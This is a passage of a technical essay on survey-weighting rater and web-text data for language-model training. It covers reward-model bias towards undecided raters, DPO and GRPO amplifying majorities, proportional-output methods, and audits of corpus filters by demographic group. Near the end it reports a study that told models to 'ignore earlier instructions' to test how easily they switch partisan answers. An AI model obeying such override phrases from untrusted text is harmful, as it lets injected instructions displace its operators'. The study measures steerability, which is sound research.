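A group model also makes it easier to change the target population. A developer could switch from all adults to current users by replacing the population shares, without refitting the group preferences, whereas direct weights require a new reward model for each target. Separate group estimates show how much a result depends on uncertain shares. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, choose among chatbots by their worst result in any group instead of fixing the shares. When they divided votes from a public leaderboard by language,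 a standard method selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while theirs selected a mixture of four models with a better result in the worst-served language group.

For now, direct weighting seems the better default for training because developers have already tried it on real preference data. A group model is worth testing when a few raters carry much of the total weight. The developer could ask a probability sample to judge pairs that neither method used in training, then compare how well each method predicts the sample's majority choices.

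## How weighted preferences become model behaviour

A survey average changes in proportion to its weights. In the original example, each extra point of weight for younger people raises support for the blunt answer by 0.4 points. A trained model's behaviour may change far more than that, or not at all. Reward training loses information about how strongly people feel, later training can make the model consistently give an answer that only a small majority preferred, and a large network can fit its data so closely that the survey weights no longer affect the result.

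### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Suppose that the developer has weighted the raters perfectly. In the target population, 70% of people lean towards response X, and each of them would choose it 70% of the time. The other 30% firmly prefer Y and would choose it 95% of the time. The expected share of votes for X is

$$0.70 \times 0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.505$$

A standard reward model trained on these votes gives X a tiny lead of about 0.02. But the Bradley–Terry model also implies a lead for each person, which economists would call a difference in utility. It is 0.85 in favour of X for the majority and 2.94 in favour of Y for the minority, so the average is

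$$0.70 \times 0.85 - 0.30 \times 2.94 = -0.29$$

X therefore wins the vote, while Y has the higher average utility. If the reference model is equally likely to give either response and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best possible model picks X 55% of the time under the pooled lead and 5% of the time under the average lead. The weights don't determine which result is right. X wins the vote when its supporters have more than about 69% of the total weight, but has the higher average utility only when they have more than about 78%.

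Averaging probabilities, as the previous section recommended for group models, gives everyone one vote. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, argue for averaging utilities, and show that standard reward learning departs from that average in a systematic way. Let $v_i$ be the value that person $i$ places on each feature of a response, and $p_i$ the probability that this person chooses the first response in a pair. If the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the values that the reward model learns are proportional to

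$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[s_i\,v_i\big], \qquad s_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]$$

The factor $s_i$ is the average variance of a person's choices. It is largest for undecided people and close to zero for nearly certain people. Someone who splits 70% to 30% on every choice has a variance of 0.21, and someone who splits 95% to 5% has 0.0475, so the less decided person gets 4.4 times the influence.

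This happens because a probability can't exceed 100%. Raising a person's lead from 0 to 1 makes them 23 points more likely to choose a response, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3 points. Aouad and colleagues give an extreme case in which 70% of people slightly prefer an option, with a lead of 1, and the rest dislike it intensely. The 70% cast enough votes for the option to make up 51% of all votes, so the standard reward model scores it higher however strongly the others dislike it.

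Survey weights don't cancel this effect. If the average variance were 0.21 for younger raters and 0.0475 for older raters, weighting to all adults would give younger raters 40% of the total weight but, by the formula above, about 75% of the influence on the reward.

Whether this counts as a bias depends on how utilities compare between people. The average-utility calculation assumes that people who choose more consistently feel more strongly, and that one unit of lead means the same for everyone, but either assumption may be false. A careful rater may choose Y 95% of the time because they reliably notice a small difference, while a careless rater may choose almost at random between responses they care about a great deal. If the minority in the example feel only half as strongly as their consistency suggests, their lead for Y falls to 1.47, and X has the higher average utility by 0.15.

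Aouad and colleagues justify the average with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It shows that a social preference meeting certain conditions must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't provide a way to put those utilities on one scale, so the developer has to judge how to do that.

In practice, the developer also can't work out the average from pooled data. A vote of 50.5% to 49.5% could come from the two groups in the example or from a population in which everybody is almost indifferent. The developer would need several judgments from each person on the same or similar pairs to tell the difference.

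The sign estimator avoids the obstacle by assuming that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under that assumption, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so knowing which response won is enough to tell which has the higher average. The estimator therefore chooses scores that put the recorded winner ahead in as many comparisons as possible, without trying to match the size of each majority. The 70/30 example isn't symmetric, and there the sign estimator would choose X too.

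Aouad and colleagues ran tests with 200 simulated people based on long interviews with real ones. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each was to prefer one response over another, for 43,834 pairs. The standard method ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the simulated population's average utility. The sign estimator did so for 8%, even though the simulated utilities weren't symmetric. This is encouraging for a change that affects only the loss function. But the utilities came from a language model's probabilities, so the test can't show that the method recovers how strongly real people feel.

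### How training amplifies a majority

The most detailed evidence on how a mixture of opinions becomes model behaviour comes from an experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers used OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's US surveys between 2017 and 2021. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

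For each comparison, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. That left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They trained on half of these and held back the rest. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to help write 25 variants of each training question, which gave between 1,300 and 2,500 examples per comparison.

Each example paired a question with one group's most common answer. Liu and colleagues built eleven versions of the data with the same questions, varying the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Survey weights would change this same share.

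They then trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2) in five ways. All began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce the given answer. Some continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes eight answers to a prompt and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Every stage before the last used balanced data.

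The result is measured as the first group's share of all answers that matched either group's most common one. Amplification is how much further this share is from 50% than the share in the training data. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model gives the Democratic answer to 90% of the questions, amplification is 20 points. The highest possible average is 25 points, because no share can exceed 100%.

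The table averages the results over the three models, three comparisons, and eight unbalanced mixtures from 10% to 90%. The range covers the nine combinations of model and comparison.

| Training stages | Amplification on questions covered in training | Range | Amplification on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 points | 13.2 to 17.3 | −5.0 points |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 points | 13.6 to 18.0 | −6.6 points |
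| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 points | 1.1 to 15.2 | −7.7 points |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 points | 0.2 to 8.4 | −10.3 points |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 points | −5.7 to 17.6 | −8.8 points |

On questions that the training data covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance in 44 of the 45 combinations. The exception was Qwen3 on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO. The exaggeration persisted when the researchers changed the random seed or the prompt, mixed in general training data, or started from models that already followed instructions.

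On new questions, the models' answers also moved towards the group that supplied more of the data, but by less than the group's share changed. Most of the movement came as that share rose from 30% to 70%, and the answers changed little outside that range. Raising a group's share from 80% to 90% might therefore hardly change a model's answers on subjects outside the training data.

The training objectives explain much of this. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probability for an answer equals that answer's share of the examples. A model that learns a 70% share perfectly gives the answer a probability of 70%, but the test recorded only the most probable answer, so 70% counted as 100%. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, amplification remained but shrank for all five paths, most of all for SFT. A chatbot that samples its answers would therefore exaggerate less than the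 table suggests.

With DPO, the exaggeration is in the probabilities themselves, as in the original example, where a 58% majority for the blunt answer became 96%. In general, if a share $q$ of comparisons favours one answer, the best possible model multiplies that answer's starting odds by

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The experiment used the same $\beta$ as that example, 0.1.

GRPO has no such formula here, because the researchers trained it without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Always giving the majority's answer would in principle earn the most reward, but GRPO learns only from differences among its eight answers. If the model gives one answer 99% of the time, all eight will agree in 92% of cases, and training then gets little or no signal. DPO tends to leave a model very confident, and the researchers tentatively suggest that this is why the amplification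 is small when GRPO follows DPO.

When the models learned to write out their reasoning before choosing, their answers followed the training mixture much more closely, almost in proportion. The mixture still determined which group the models' answers matched, so reasoning didn't make them neutral. But a developer who weights data for a model that reasons may get behaviour closer to the weighted average.

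The experiment's labels exaggerate how much weighting would matter with real raters. Each group's most common answer stood for the whole group, even when the group was almost evenly split and the two groups' answers were similar overall. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans chose an answer, raising the Democrats' share of the data from 50% to 70% would raise support for that answer from 50% to 52% in a dataset of individual answers. In the experiment, support would have risen from 50% to 70%. Training could still amplify the two-point change, but it would start from a much smaller imbalance.

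### Why balanced data may not undo an earlier leaning

Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training could remove a model's existing preference. They started with eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT brought every version back to equal agreement when the new data were close to balanced (40% to 60% Democratic). DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started.

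This follows from the formula above. When the data are balanced, $q$ is 50% and the multiplier is 1, so the best possible model keeps its starting odds. DPO changes a model relative to its starting point, while SFT trains it towards the shares in the data. If a model favours one answer by 99 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the opposing answer must win about 61% of the comparisons to bring the model to even odds. In the experiment, too, models with an extreme leaning needed a clear majority of opposing opinions.

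A developer could weight raters so that the two sides match the population exactly, train with DPO, and still get a model with its old leaning. That leaning may come from earlier post-training or, like many political leanings, from pretraining. Giving the opposing side extra weight could correct the model, but the weights would then no longer describe the population. It seems better to correct the starting model first, with SFT on representative answers.

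Combining DPO and GRPO made an earlier leaning even harder to remove. When SFT was followed by DPO and then GRPO, 17 of the 33 starting models (eleven versions of each of the three) did not reach equal agreement on the party questions at any mixture. When GRPO came before DPO, 10 of the 33 did not. The first order, which preserved old preferences most, had also amplified new data least.

A model's bias can also spread to other models trained on its output. When the researchers trained smaller models on biased Llama models' answers to reasoning, knowledge and mathematics questions, the smaller models picked up the bias, even though the data contained no opinion questions. A developer who weights human raters carefully but also trains on another model's output may therefore introduce that model's preferences.

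### When large networks ignore the weights

Amplification makes weights matter too much. With enough training, they can also stop mattering, as happened in the experiments by Byrd and Lipton described earlier. The reason lies in the shape of the loss. Suppose that a comparison has weight $w$ and the model gives the recorded winner a lead of $m$. Once the lead is large, the weighted loss is approximately

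$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

A weight of 3.5, the ratio between older and younger raters in the original example, therefore has the same effect as reducing the lead by log 3.5, or 1.25. This reduction matters when leads are around 1. But if a network ranks every pair the way the pair's rater did, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, so the leads keep growing, and a reduction of 1.25 is negligible once they reach 50.

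Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal theory of this fading. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the cause is the exponential in the loss, not the size of the network. They proposed a loss that shrinks more slowly as the lead $m$ grows, for example as $1/m$. With the standard loss, a comparison with weight 3.5 and a lead of 100 counts like an unweighted comparison with a lead of 98.75. With the $1/m$ loss, it counts like one with a lead of 28.6, so training continues to increase the lead.

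In image classification, models trained with their loss were up to 9 points more accurate than models trained with the standard weighted loss. The loss has two drawbacks for survey weighting. First, it isn't the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so its scores no longer translate directly into the share of people who prefer a response. Second, in the case Wang and colleagues analysed, the best weights were roughly the cube of the usual ones. If one class is ten times as common as the other, the best weight for the rare class is about 1,000 instead of 10. Such weights may improve accuracy, but they no longer represent population shares.

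The effect of weights can fade during training even when some labels are wrong. Byrd and Lipton mislabelled 5% of their training images at random, but the network memorised the wrong labels and the weights still had little effect. Removing examples of one class did change the network's answers. Choosing a panel, as DemPO does, should therefore keep its effect even when the effect of weights fades. However, DemPO's weighted model made only two passes through its data, so fading probably doesn't explain why the panel did better.

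The effect of the weights faded slowly, however. Developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four passes, but Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 before models with extreme weights stabilised. *Thumb on the Scale* cites evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones, so today's models might reach that point sooner.

Recent evidence from language models concerns pretraining. In the experiment described earlier, *Beyond Data Schedule* trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on seven tokens of general text for every token of mathematics. Doubling the weight on the mathematics loss raised the GSM8K score from 27.7 to 38.6. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose slightly, from 31.4 to 32.3. Larger weights improved mathematics further but eventually reduced general knowledge.

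The order of the text also mattered. Models that saw all the general text first and the mathematics last scored 36.6 on GSM8K, while those that saw the same text in the opposite order scored 0.8. The weights had a lasting effect in these runs, probably because a model of this size can't memorise 30 billion tokens. Preference datasets are far smaller, and as of late 2026 nobody appears to have published a test of whether the effect of rater weights fades as language models train on such datasets. A developer could test this by training two reward models with very different rater weights and checking, after each pass through the data, whether their predictions on new pairs converge.

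### Making output proportional to the population

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, designed a method to prevent a narrow majority from taking over a model's behaviour. They want a model to give each response about as often as people in the population would choose it first. They set out four conditions, which social choice theorists call axioms:

- Monotonicity means that a response can't become less likely because people rank it higher.
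- Pareto efficiency means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the model favours it too.
- Population-proportional alignment means that each response gets at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its proportional share. If 30% of people like a response best and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the model must give it at least 15% of the time. An $\alpha$ of 1 is exact proportionality.
- Population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Only a group that makes up the whole population can make the model give its favourite response every time.

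Without the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, standard RLHF fails the last two. A rule that social choice theorists call "random dictatorship" satisfies all four by picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite response. But comparisons of pairs don't reveal people's favourites. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, and B is nobody's favourite. If people were instead spread evenly over all six possible rankings, every pair would still split 50–50, but a third of people would like B best.

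Kim and colleagues therefore work with an upper limit. Anyone whose favourite is A will choose it against every alternative, so A's share of favourites can't exceed its worst result in any pairing. Call this limit $u_i$ for response $i$. The model gives each response with probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

With only two responses, this is the share of people who prefer each one. In the original example, the model would be blunt 46% of the time instead of 17%, matching the weighted survey estimate. A one-point error in the estimate would change its behaviour by one point.

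The guarantee weakens with more responses. If half the population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, all three limits are 50%, so the model gives each response a third of the time. A and C get two-thirds of their proportional share, and B gets a third of the output although nobody ranks it first. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than $2/M$ of the proportional share, which is two-thirds for three responses and a fifth for ten.

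Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. If one response beats every other in a head-to-head vote, majority rule would have the model always give that response, so the others would get no share of the output. Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually shifts the model from proportional output towards always giving the winner.

The experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred standard RLHF's recommendations to a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but it never recommended at least one group's favourite, so $\alpha$ was zero. People preferred the proportional method's recommendations 60% of the time, and its $\alpha$ was 0.49. Increasing the majority setting eventually gave the same results as RLHF.

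The results with a language model were weaker. On invented questions about favourite colours, with ten options and 1,000 simulated people, the method raised $\alpha$ from 0.00 with DPO to 0.09, so the worst-served group still got only 9% of its proportional share. The win rate fell from 86% to 62%. On ordinary prompts, where GPT-4.1 simulated raters who wanted different styles, $\alpha$ rose from 0.38 to 0.50 and the win rate barely fell. For simulated raters who wanted different levels of expertise, $\alpha$ rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. The method is a promising way to stop small majorities from dominating, but no human raters took part in the language-model tests.

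### Proportional, compromise or adapted answers

A proportional model matches the population overall but doesn't necessarily give each user what they want. In the original example, the target population is 40% younger people and 60% older people, and 70% of the younger people and 30% of the older people prefer blunt answers. The table shows how often people would get the style they prefer.

| Model's behaviour | Younger people | Older people | Everyone |
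|---|---|---|---|
| Always tactful | 30% | 70% | 54% |
| Blunt 46% of the time, at random | 48% | 52% | 50% |
| Blunt to younger users, tactful to older ones | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follows each user's stated preference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random proportional output treats the two groups more equally than always following the majority, but it satisfies slightly fewer people overall. It also gives the same user different styles on different days for no apparent reason. For matters such as tone, adapting to the user is clearly better, and asking users what they prefer is better than guessing from their age.

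Proportional output makes more sense when variety is part of the purpose. Twenty versions of the majority's view would poorly serve someone who asks for twenty opinions on a tax proposal, or for short stories about families. Proportional output makes little sense for safety rules. If 5% of people think a chatbot should help with a dangerous request, that isn't a reason for it to help 5% of the time.

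A compromise can be better than either side's favourite. Suppose that everyone in the earlier population, split between A, B, C and C, B, A, gives their favourite a value of 1, B a value of 0.8 and their last choice 0. B then has an average value of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for A and C, but exact proportionality would never produce B because it depends only on first choices. If people valued B at only 0.2, A or C would be better on average. Choosing between the compromise and a favourite therefore requires knowing how strong people's preferences are, which again raises the problem of comparing utilities.

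In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) propose building compromises by maximising a weighted average of people's utilities, subject to limits on harm to any person or group. Survey weights could serve as the weights in the average, while the limits would protect a small group that the average might sacrifice. They also show that random dictatorship gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. But their framework requires an estimate of each person's utilities on a common scale, which ordinary preference data don't provide.

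Their test cases include the allocation of donated kidneys. Adapting to the user isn't an option there, because a kidney can go to only one patient and the decision affects everyone who is waiting. The same applies, with lower stakes, when a chatbot writes to or about someone other than the user. A compromise with limits on harm seems the better aim in such cases, while adaptation seems better when an answer mainly affects the person who asked for it.

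Adaptation also depends on how easily instructions can move a model away from its defaults, which training history may affect. Liu and colleagues told versions of Llama to ignore earlier instructions and choose the opposing party's answer. Models that were neutral after both training stages switched answers on 58% of the relevant questions. Models that started with a partisan leaning and became neutral in the second stage switched on only 5% to 7%, although both groups had looked equally balanced before the test. This was a crude test of one model and one trait, and resisting such a command is sometimes desirable. Still, a developer who wants a model to adapt to its users should probably balance the data in the first stage of post-training instead of correcting a leaning later.

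If a model adapts well, survey weights matter less for users who say what they want. The weights would still shape the default for everyone else, including people who never change a setting and people whose preferences the model has no information about.

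## Estimating who wrote the web text

Nobody surveyed the writers of web text, so a developer has to estimate who they are and how likely their text was to end up in the training data. In *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, Rogers (2021) responds to a reviewer who considered such data too large to be a sample at all. Rogers argues that people have unequal access to technology and unequal means of protecting their privacy and copyright, and that platforms such as Facebook keep huge amounts of speech out of reach. Even trillions of words are therefore a sample, and as with the vaccine surveys, size doesn't make them representative.

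### Six steps from a person to a corpus

A person's words reach a corpus only if the person is online, publishes something that anyone can open, and does so on a site that a crawler (a program that copies web pages) visits. The text must then pass a language filter and a quality filter, and survive deduplication, which removes repeated text. Each step has its own probability, which applies only to text that got through the earlier steps. The chance that a member of group $g$ ends up in the corpus is the product of all six:

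$$\pi_g = s_{g,1} \times s_{g,2} \times \dots \times s_{g,6}$$

The table uses invented figures for two groups.

| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Is online | 95% | 80% |
| Publishes openly | 20% | 10% |
| Crawler copies the text | 60% | 50% |
| Passes the language filter | 98% | 90% |
| Passes the quality filter | 50% | 35% |
| Survives deduplication | 80% | 80% |
| Ends up in the corpus | 4.5% | 1.0% |

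Members of group A are 4.4 times as likely as members of group B to end up in the corpus, although no single step favours them by more than a factor of two. Writers in group B would need weights 4.4 times as large as group A's, even before the developer allows for how much each person writes. Errors also multiply across the steps, so if group B's true pass rate at the quality filter were 30%, its weights would need to be 5.2 times as large as group A's.

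The first two steps are the hardest to measure, because people who never publish leave nothing in the corpus to count. Surveys of platform users provide some evidence. Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, compared US census figures with Pew surveys of Twitter users. The median age was 39 in the average county they studied and about 29 on Twitter, and 22% of people in the county had a bachelor's degree, compared with 43% on Twitter.

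*From Languages to Geographies* (2024) compares where three groups live: all speakers of a language, the Facebook and Instagram users who speak it, and the people whose tweets are in a research dataset. A geographic gap between the first two groups suggests unequal access to social media, and a gap between the last two suggests unequal posting or data collection.

Site owners can refuse crawling. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes how the developers of Apertus, an open language model, removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawlers by January 2025. If newspapers opt out more often than hobby bloggers, removing their text reduces journalists' share of the corpus. The developers also kept the third of documents with the highest quality scores in some languages and a random third in the others, so the same kind of blog post could have a different chance of being kept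 depending on its language.

Deduplication could make the mix of writers either more or less representative. Reducing a press release that appears on 1,000 sites to one copy stops its author from counting 1,000 times. But deduplication also reduces the share of any group whose writing other people often copy. The audits discussed below test language, quality and toxicity filters, usually one at a time, and don't measure which groups lose text to deduplication.

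### Text by a group, about a group and in its dialect

Suppose a Black historian writes about medieval France in standard English, a white reporter profiles a Black athlete, and a shoe company advertises in imitation African American slang. The historian's article is by a Black author, the profile is about a Black person, and the advertisement resembles a Black dialect. If the target population is writers, only the historian's article should count towards the share of Black writers. So a filter that removes many mentions of a group doesn't necessarily remove much of that group's writing.

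### Whose websites the filters remove

The best evidence about text by different groups comes from *AboutMe*, by Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024). From Common Crawl snapshots made between 2020 and 2023, they collected 10.3 million websites with an "about me" or "about us" page. They extracted the creators' interests, occupations and locations from these pages, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. The filters came from work on earlier models, such as GPT-3 and Llama.

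One filter imitated GPT-3's, which favours text that resembles Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages would remove 33% of pages by home inspectors, and keeping only the highest-scoring 10% would keep 38% of those by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. Topic generally had a stronger effect than the other characteristics, so home inspectors may lose pages mainly because of what they write about.

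Language filters disadvantaged people in Asia. One filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although every page had already passed a looser test for English. The filters sometimes mistook the names of people, places and products for another language, while other pages did mix languages. Asian pages had the lowest scores on all the language filters even when Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic.

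Simple rules about length, repetition and common words had a smaller effect, removing 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. Eastern Asia's share relative to Northern Europe's fell by only about 7%. Removing a small part of the corpus therefore changes the mix of writers much less than keeping only the best-scoring tenth.

The evidence on wealth is mixed. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of US high-school newspapers in which Gururangan and colleagues found that quality filters of this kind favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's filter scores and its gross domestic product. They did not study race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages.

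### Whom the removed text is about

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied text about people. They searched five samples of about 100,000 English documents from Common Crawl for names of people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions, 21.5% of them of women. The table combines their figures for people of Western and post-colonial origin and shows four of the seven filters they tested.

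| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share of the remaining mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 21.5% |
| List of sexual words | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

The harm filters removed mentions of women at higher rates, as Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise, but they removed so little text that women's share barely changed. The quality filters removed far more text and raised women's share. Origin had no consistent effect. The Wikipedia filter removed more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western men, and the Reddit filter removed fewer.

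In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended this work to sentences that mention a gender identity or region. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, the list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people, 48.5% of those about cisgender (not transgender) people and 99.3% of those about Central Americans. Because these rates exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they don't measure how much of the text about each group is removed from the web data.

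Two students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged. This suggests that the filters flag a lot of acceptable text, although the sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The audit also can't show who wrote the sentences. A sentence about transgender people may come from a transgender writer, a journalist or someone hostile to them.

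### Dialects and spelling

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 pretraining corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. A classifier labelled between 0.0009% and 0.18% of documents as this variety. Black people make up about 12% of US adults, but the gap doesn't mean that they wrote so little of the text, because people who speak this way with friends may write a recipe or a company web page in standard English.

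The figures do show that filters can make a rare variety much rarer. Filtering C4, a widely used corpus, with a list of banned words removed 37% of the documents with this label but only about 8% of all documents. Documents with this label were about one-thirtieth as common in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages from the FineWeb corpus, as in FineWeb itself. Of the 16 newer filters that Deas and colleagues tested on web text, 13 gave lower scores to African American Language than to the English associated with white Americans.

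Much of the text with this label doesn't seem to come from the community. Three annotators who speak the variety judged 1,054 texts from C4. They thought 51% of the texts from the filtered version that had features of the variety were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and that 70% of those didn't look human-written. Some of the others came from companies' social media accounts. About 12% of the documents with this label in filtered C4 shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics. A developer who increased the weight of these documents would also amplify song lyrics, advertising and machine-written text.

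Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, classified text as American or British by checking whether its phrases are more common in American or British books. Across six pretraining corpora, the share of text classified as American ranged from 72% (Wikipedia) to 80% (a collection of books). This measures the variety of English, not the writer's nationality. A German company may use American spelling, and the method has to classify a Nigerian blog as either American or British.

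### Inferring traits from addresses, places and profiles

Self-descriptions are the most direct source of information about authors. Lucy and colleagues used them to assign a country to 63% of their sites, compared with 10% using country domains such as .uk. A manual check suggested that 91% of the labels were right. However, the method works only for sites with an "about" page.

Web addresses are available for every page but provide much less information. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) inferred a country for 26% of 30.9 billion documents from their addresses, using domains, language codes and a table built from earlier crawls. Even their high-confidence labels matched the region declared in the page's code only 41% of the time and the location of the server 22% of the time. For example, an Egyptian recipe in Arabic might be hosted on a French server under a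 .com address. Al Ghussin and colleagues warn that their labels don't show where a page's writer lives. The unlabeled 74% are also unlikely to be a random sample, since American sites mostly use .com and so provide fewer clues than British ones.

Location can stand in for traits that people don't state. *Mining the Demographics of Political Sentiment from Twitter* (2017) describes a classifier trained on 88 million tweets from 424 US counties. The researchers didn't know individual users' traits, so they used each county's demographics as the expected mix among its users. This assumption is risky for survey weighting. If 20% of a county's residents are over 65 and the developer assumes that 20% of its writers are too, the weight for older people there is 1, and the weighting can't correct for their over- or underrepresentation among the county's writers. It can still correct for differences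 in how much text comes from each county.

Researchers have also inferred demographic traits from social media accounts. Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, trained a model to infer Twitter users' traits from their names, biographies and photos. On accounts in 32 languages, its F1 score was 0.92 for gender but only 0.43 for four age bands. Giorgi and colleagues instead used the words in people's posts. Their classifiers correctly identified gender 90% of the time and education, divided into three levels, 62% of the time.

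Inferring writers' traits from the text itself is especially problematic for training data. A classifier that recognises older writers by their old-fashioned vocabulary will miss those who write like everyone else, so weighting would amplify the older people who best fit the stereotype. Wang and colleagues avoided using tweets partly for this reason.

### How classification errors corrupt a weight

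Even a fairly accurate classifier can badly misstate the size of a small group. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 writers, 100 of whom belong to a group, and a classifier is right 80% of the time for members and non-members alike. It identifies 80 of the 100 members as members, but also 180 of the 900 non-members. The group's share appears to be 26% instead of 10%, and 69% of the people identified as members don't belong to the group.

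If the group makes up 20% of the target population, its correct weight is 0.20/0.10, or 2. The developer instead calculates 0.20/0.26, or 0.77, which reduces the group's influence when it should have increased. After weighting, actual members have 8.3% of the total weight, down from 10%.

The developer can correct the share if the classifier's error rates are known. Let $q$ be the share of writers with the label, $a$ the probability that the classifier recognises a member, and $b$ the probability that it wrongly labels a non-member. Then $q = ap + b(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true share, so

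$$p = \frac{q - b}{a - b} = \frac{0.26 - 0.20}{0.80 - 0.20} = 0.10$$

This correction is very sensitive to the error rates. If the classifier mislabels only 15% of non-members on web text, the measured share falls to 21.5%. A developer who still assumes a 20% error rate would estimate the true share at 2.5% and set the weight at 8.

Getting the share right doesn't fix the individual labels either. If the developer gives everyone with the label a weight of 2 and everyone else 0.89, actual members end up with 15% of the total weight instead of 20%. This also doubles the weight of the 180 non-members wrongly given the label, who probably aren't typical of non-members.

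Classification errors distort the estimated shares of large groups less. Nayeem and Rafiei's method was 93% accurate on a test set of news articles. If it is equally accurate for both varieties and works as well on web text, a measured American share of 74% implies a true share of about 78%.

But accuracy on web text may be much worse than in the original tests. Deas and colleagues applied a dialect classifier designed for tweets to documents from C4. Annotators found features of African American Language in 45% of the documents that the classifier gave a 50% to 60% probability of being in that variety, but in only 23% of those it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms and artists' names. Keeping only the documents with the highest probabilities would therefore have made the data worse.

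### Reweighted social media against known outcomes

Researchers have tested this kind of weighting on social media, where each account has an identifiable owner. Giorgi and colleagues used tweets from 6.06 million people to predict heart disease deaths, suicides, life satisfaction and poor health in up to 2,041 US counties. They inferred each user's age, gender, income and education, weighted the users in each county to match its census figures, and predicted the outcomes from the weighted word use. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, where 1 would be perfect.

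| Weighting | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.640 |
| Age | 0.487 |
| Gender | 0.641 |
| Income | 0.599 |
| Education | 0.648 |
| All four traits, with raking | 0.541 |
| Income, with the corrections below | 0.677 |

Standard weighting usually made the predictions worse. One reason is that the classifiers pulled their estimates towards the average of their training data. They put the median Twitter user's age at 22, compared with about 29 in Pew's surveys, so older categories looked almost empty and got very large weights. Some counties also had only 100 users to divide among many categories.

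Giorgi and colleagues first stretched the inferred traits to match Pew's national figures for Twitter. They then merged neighbouring categories until each had at least 50 users, and smoothed each category's share of the sample:

$$\tilde p_g = \frac{n_g + k P_g}{n + k}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of users in the category, $n$ the number in the county, and $P_g$ the category's census share. This is equivalent to adding $k$ imaginary users who match the census. If a county has 100 users and one of them is in a category that makes up 20% of the population, that category's weight is 20 without smoothing and 7.3 with $k = 10$.

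Together, these changes raised the average correlation to 0.677, and the correlation for life satisfaction from 0.445 to 0.542. The true gain may be a little smaller, because Giorgi and colleagues chose the traits and settings that worked best on these same outcomes. Still, the tests show that weighting on inferred traits can improve estimates, and that careless weighting can make them worse than using no weights.

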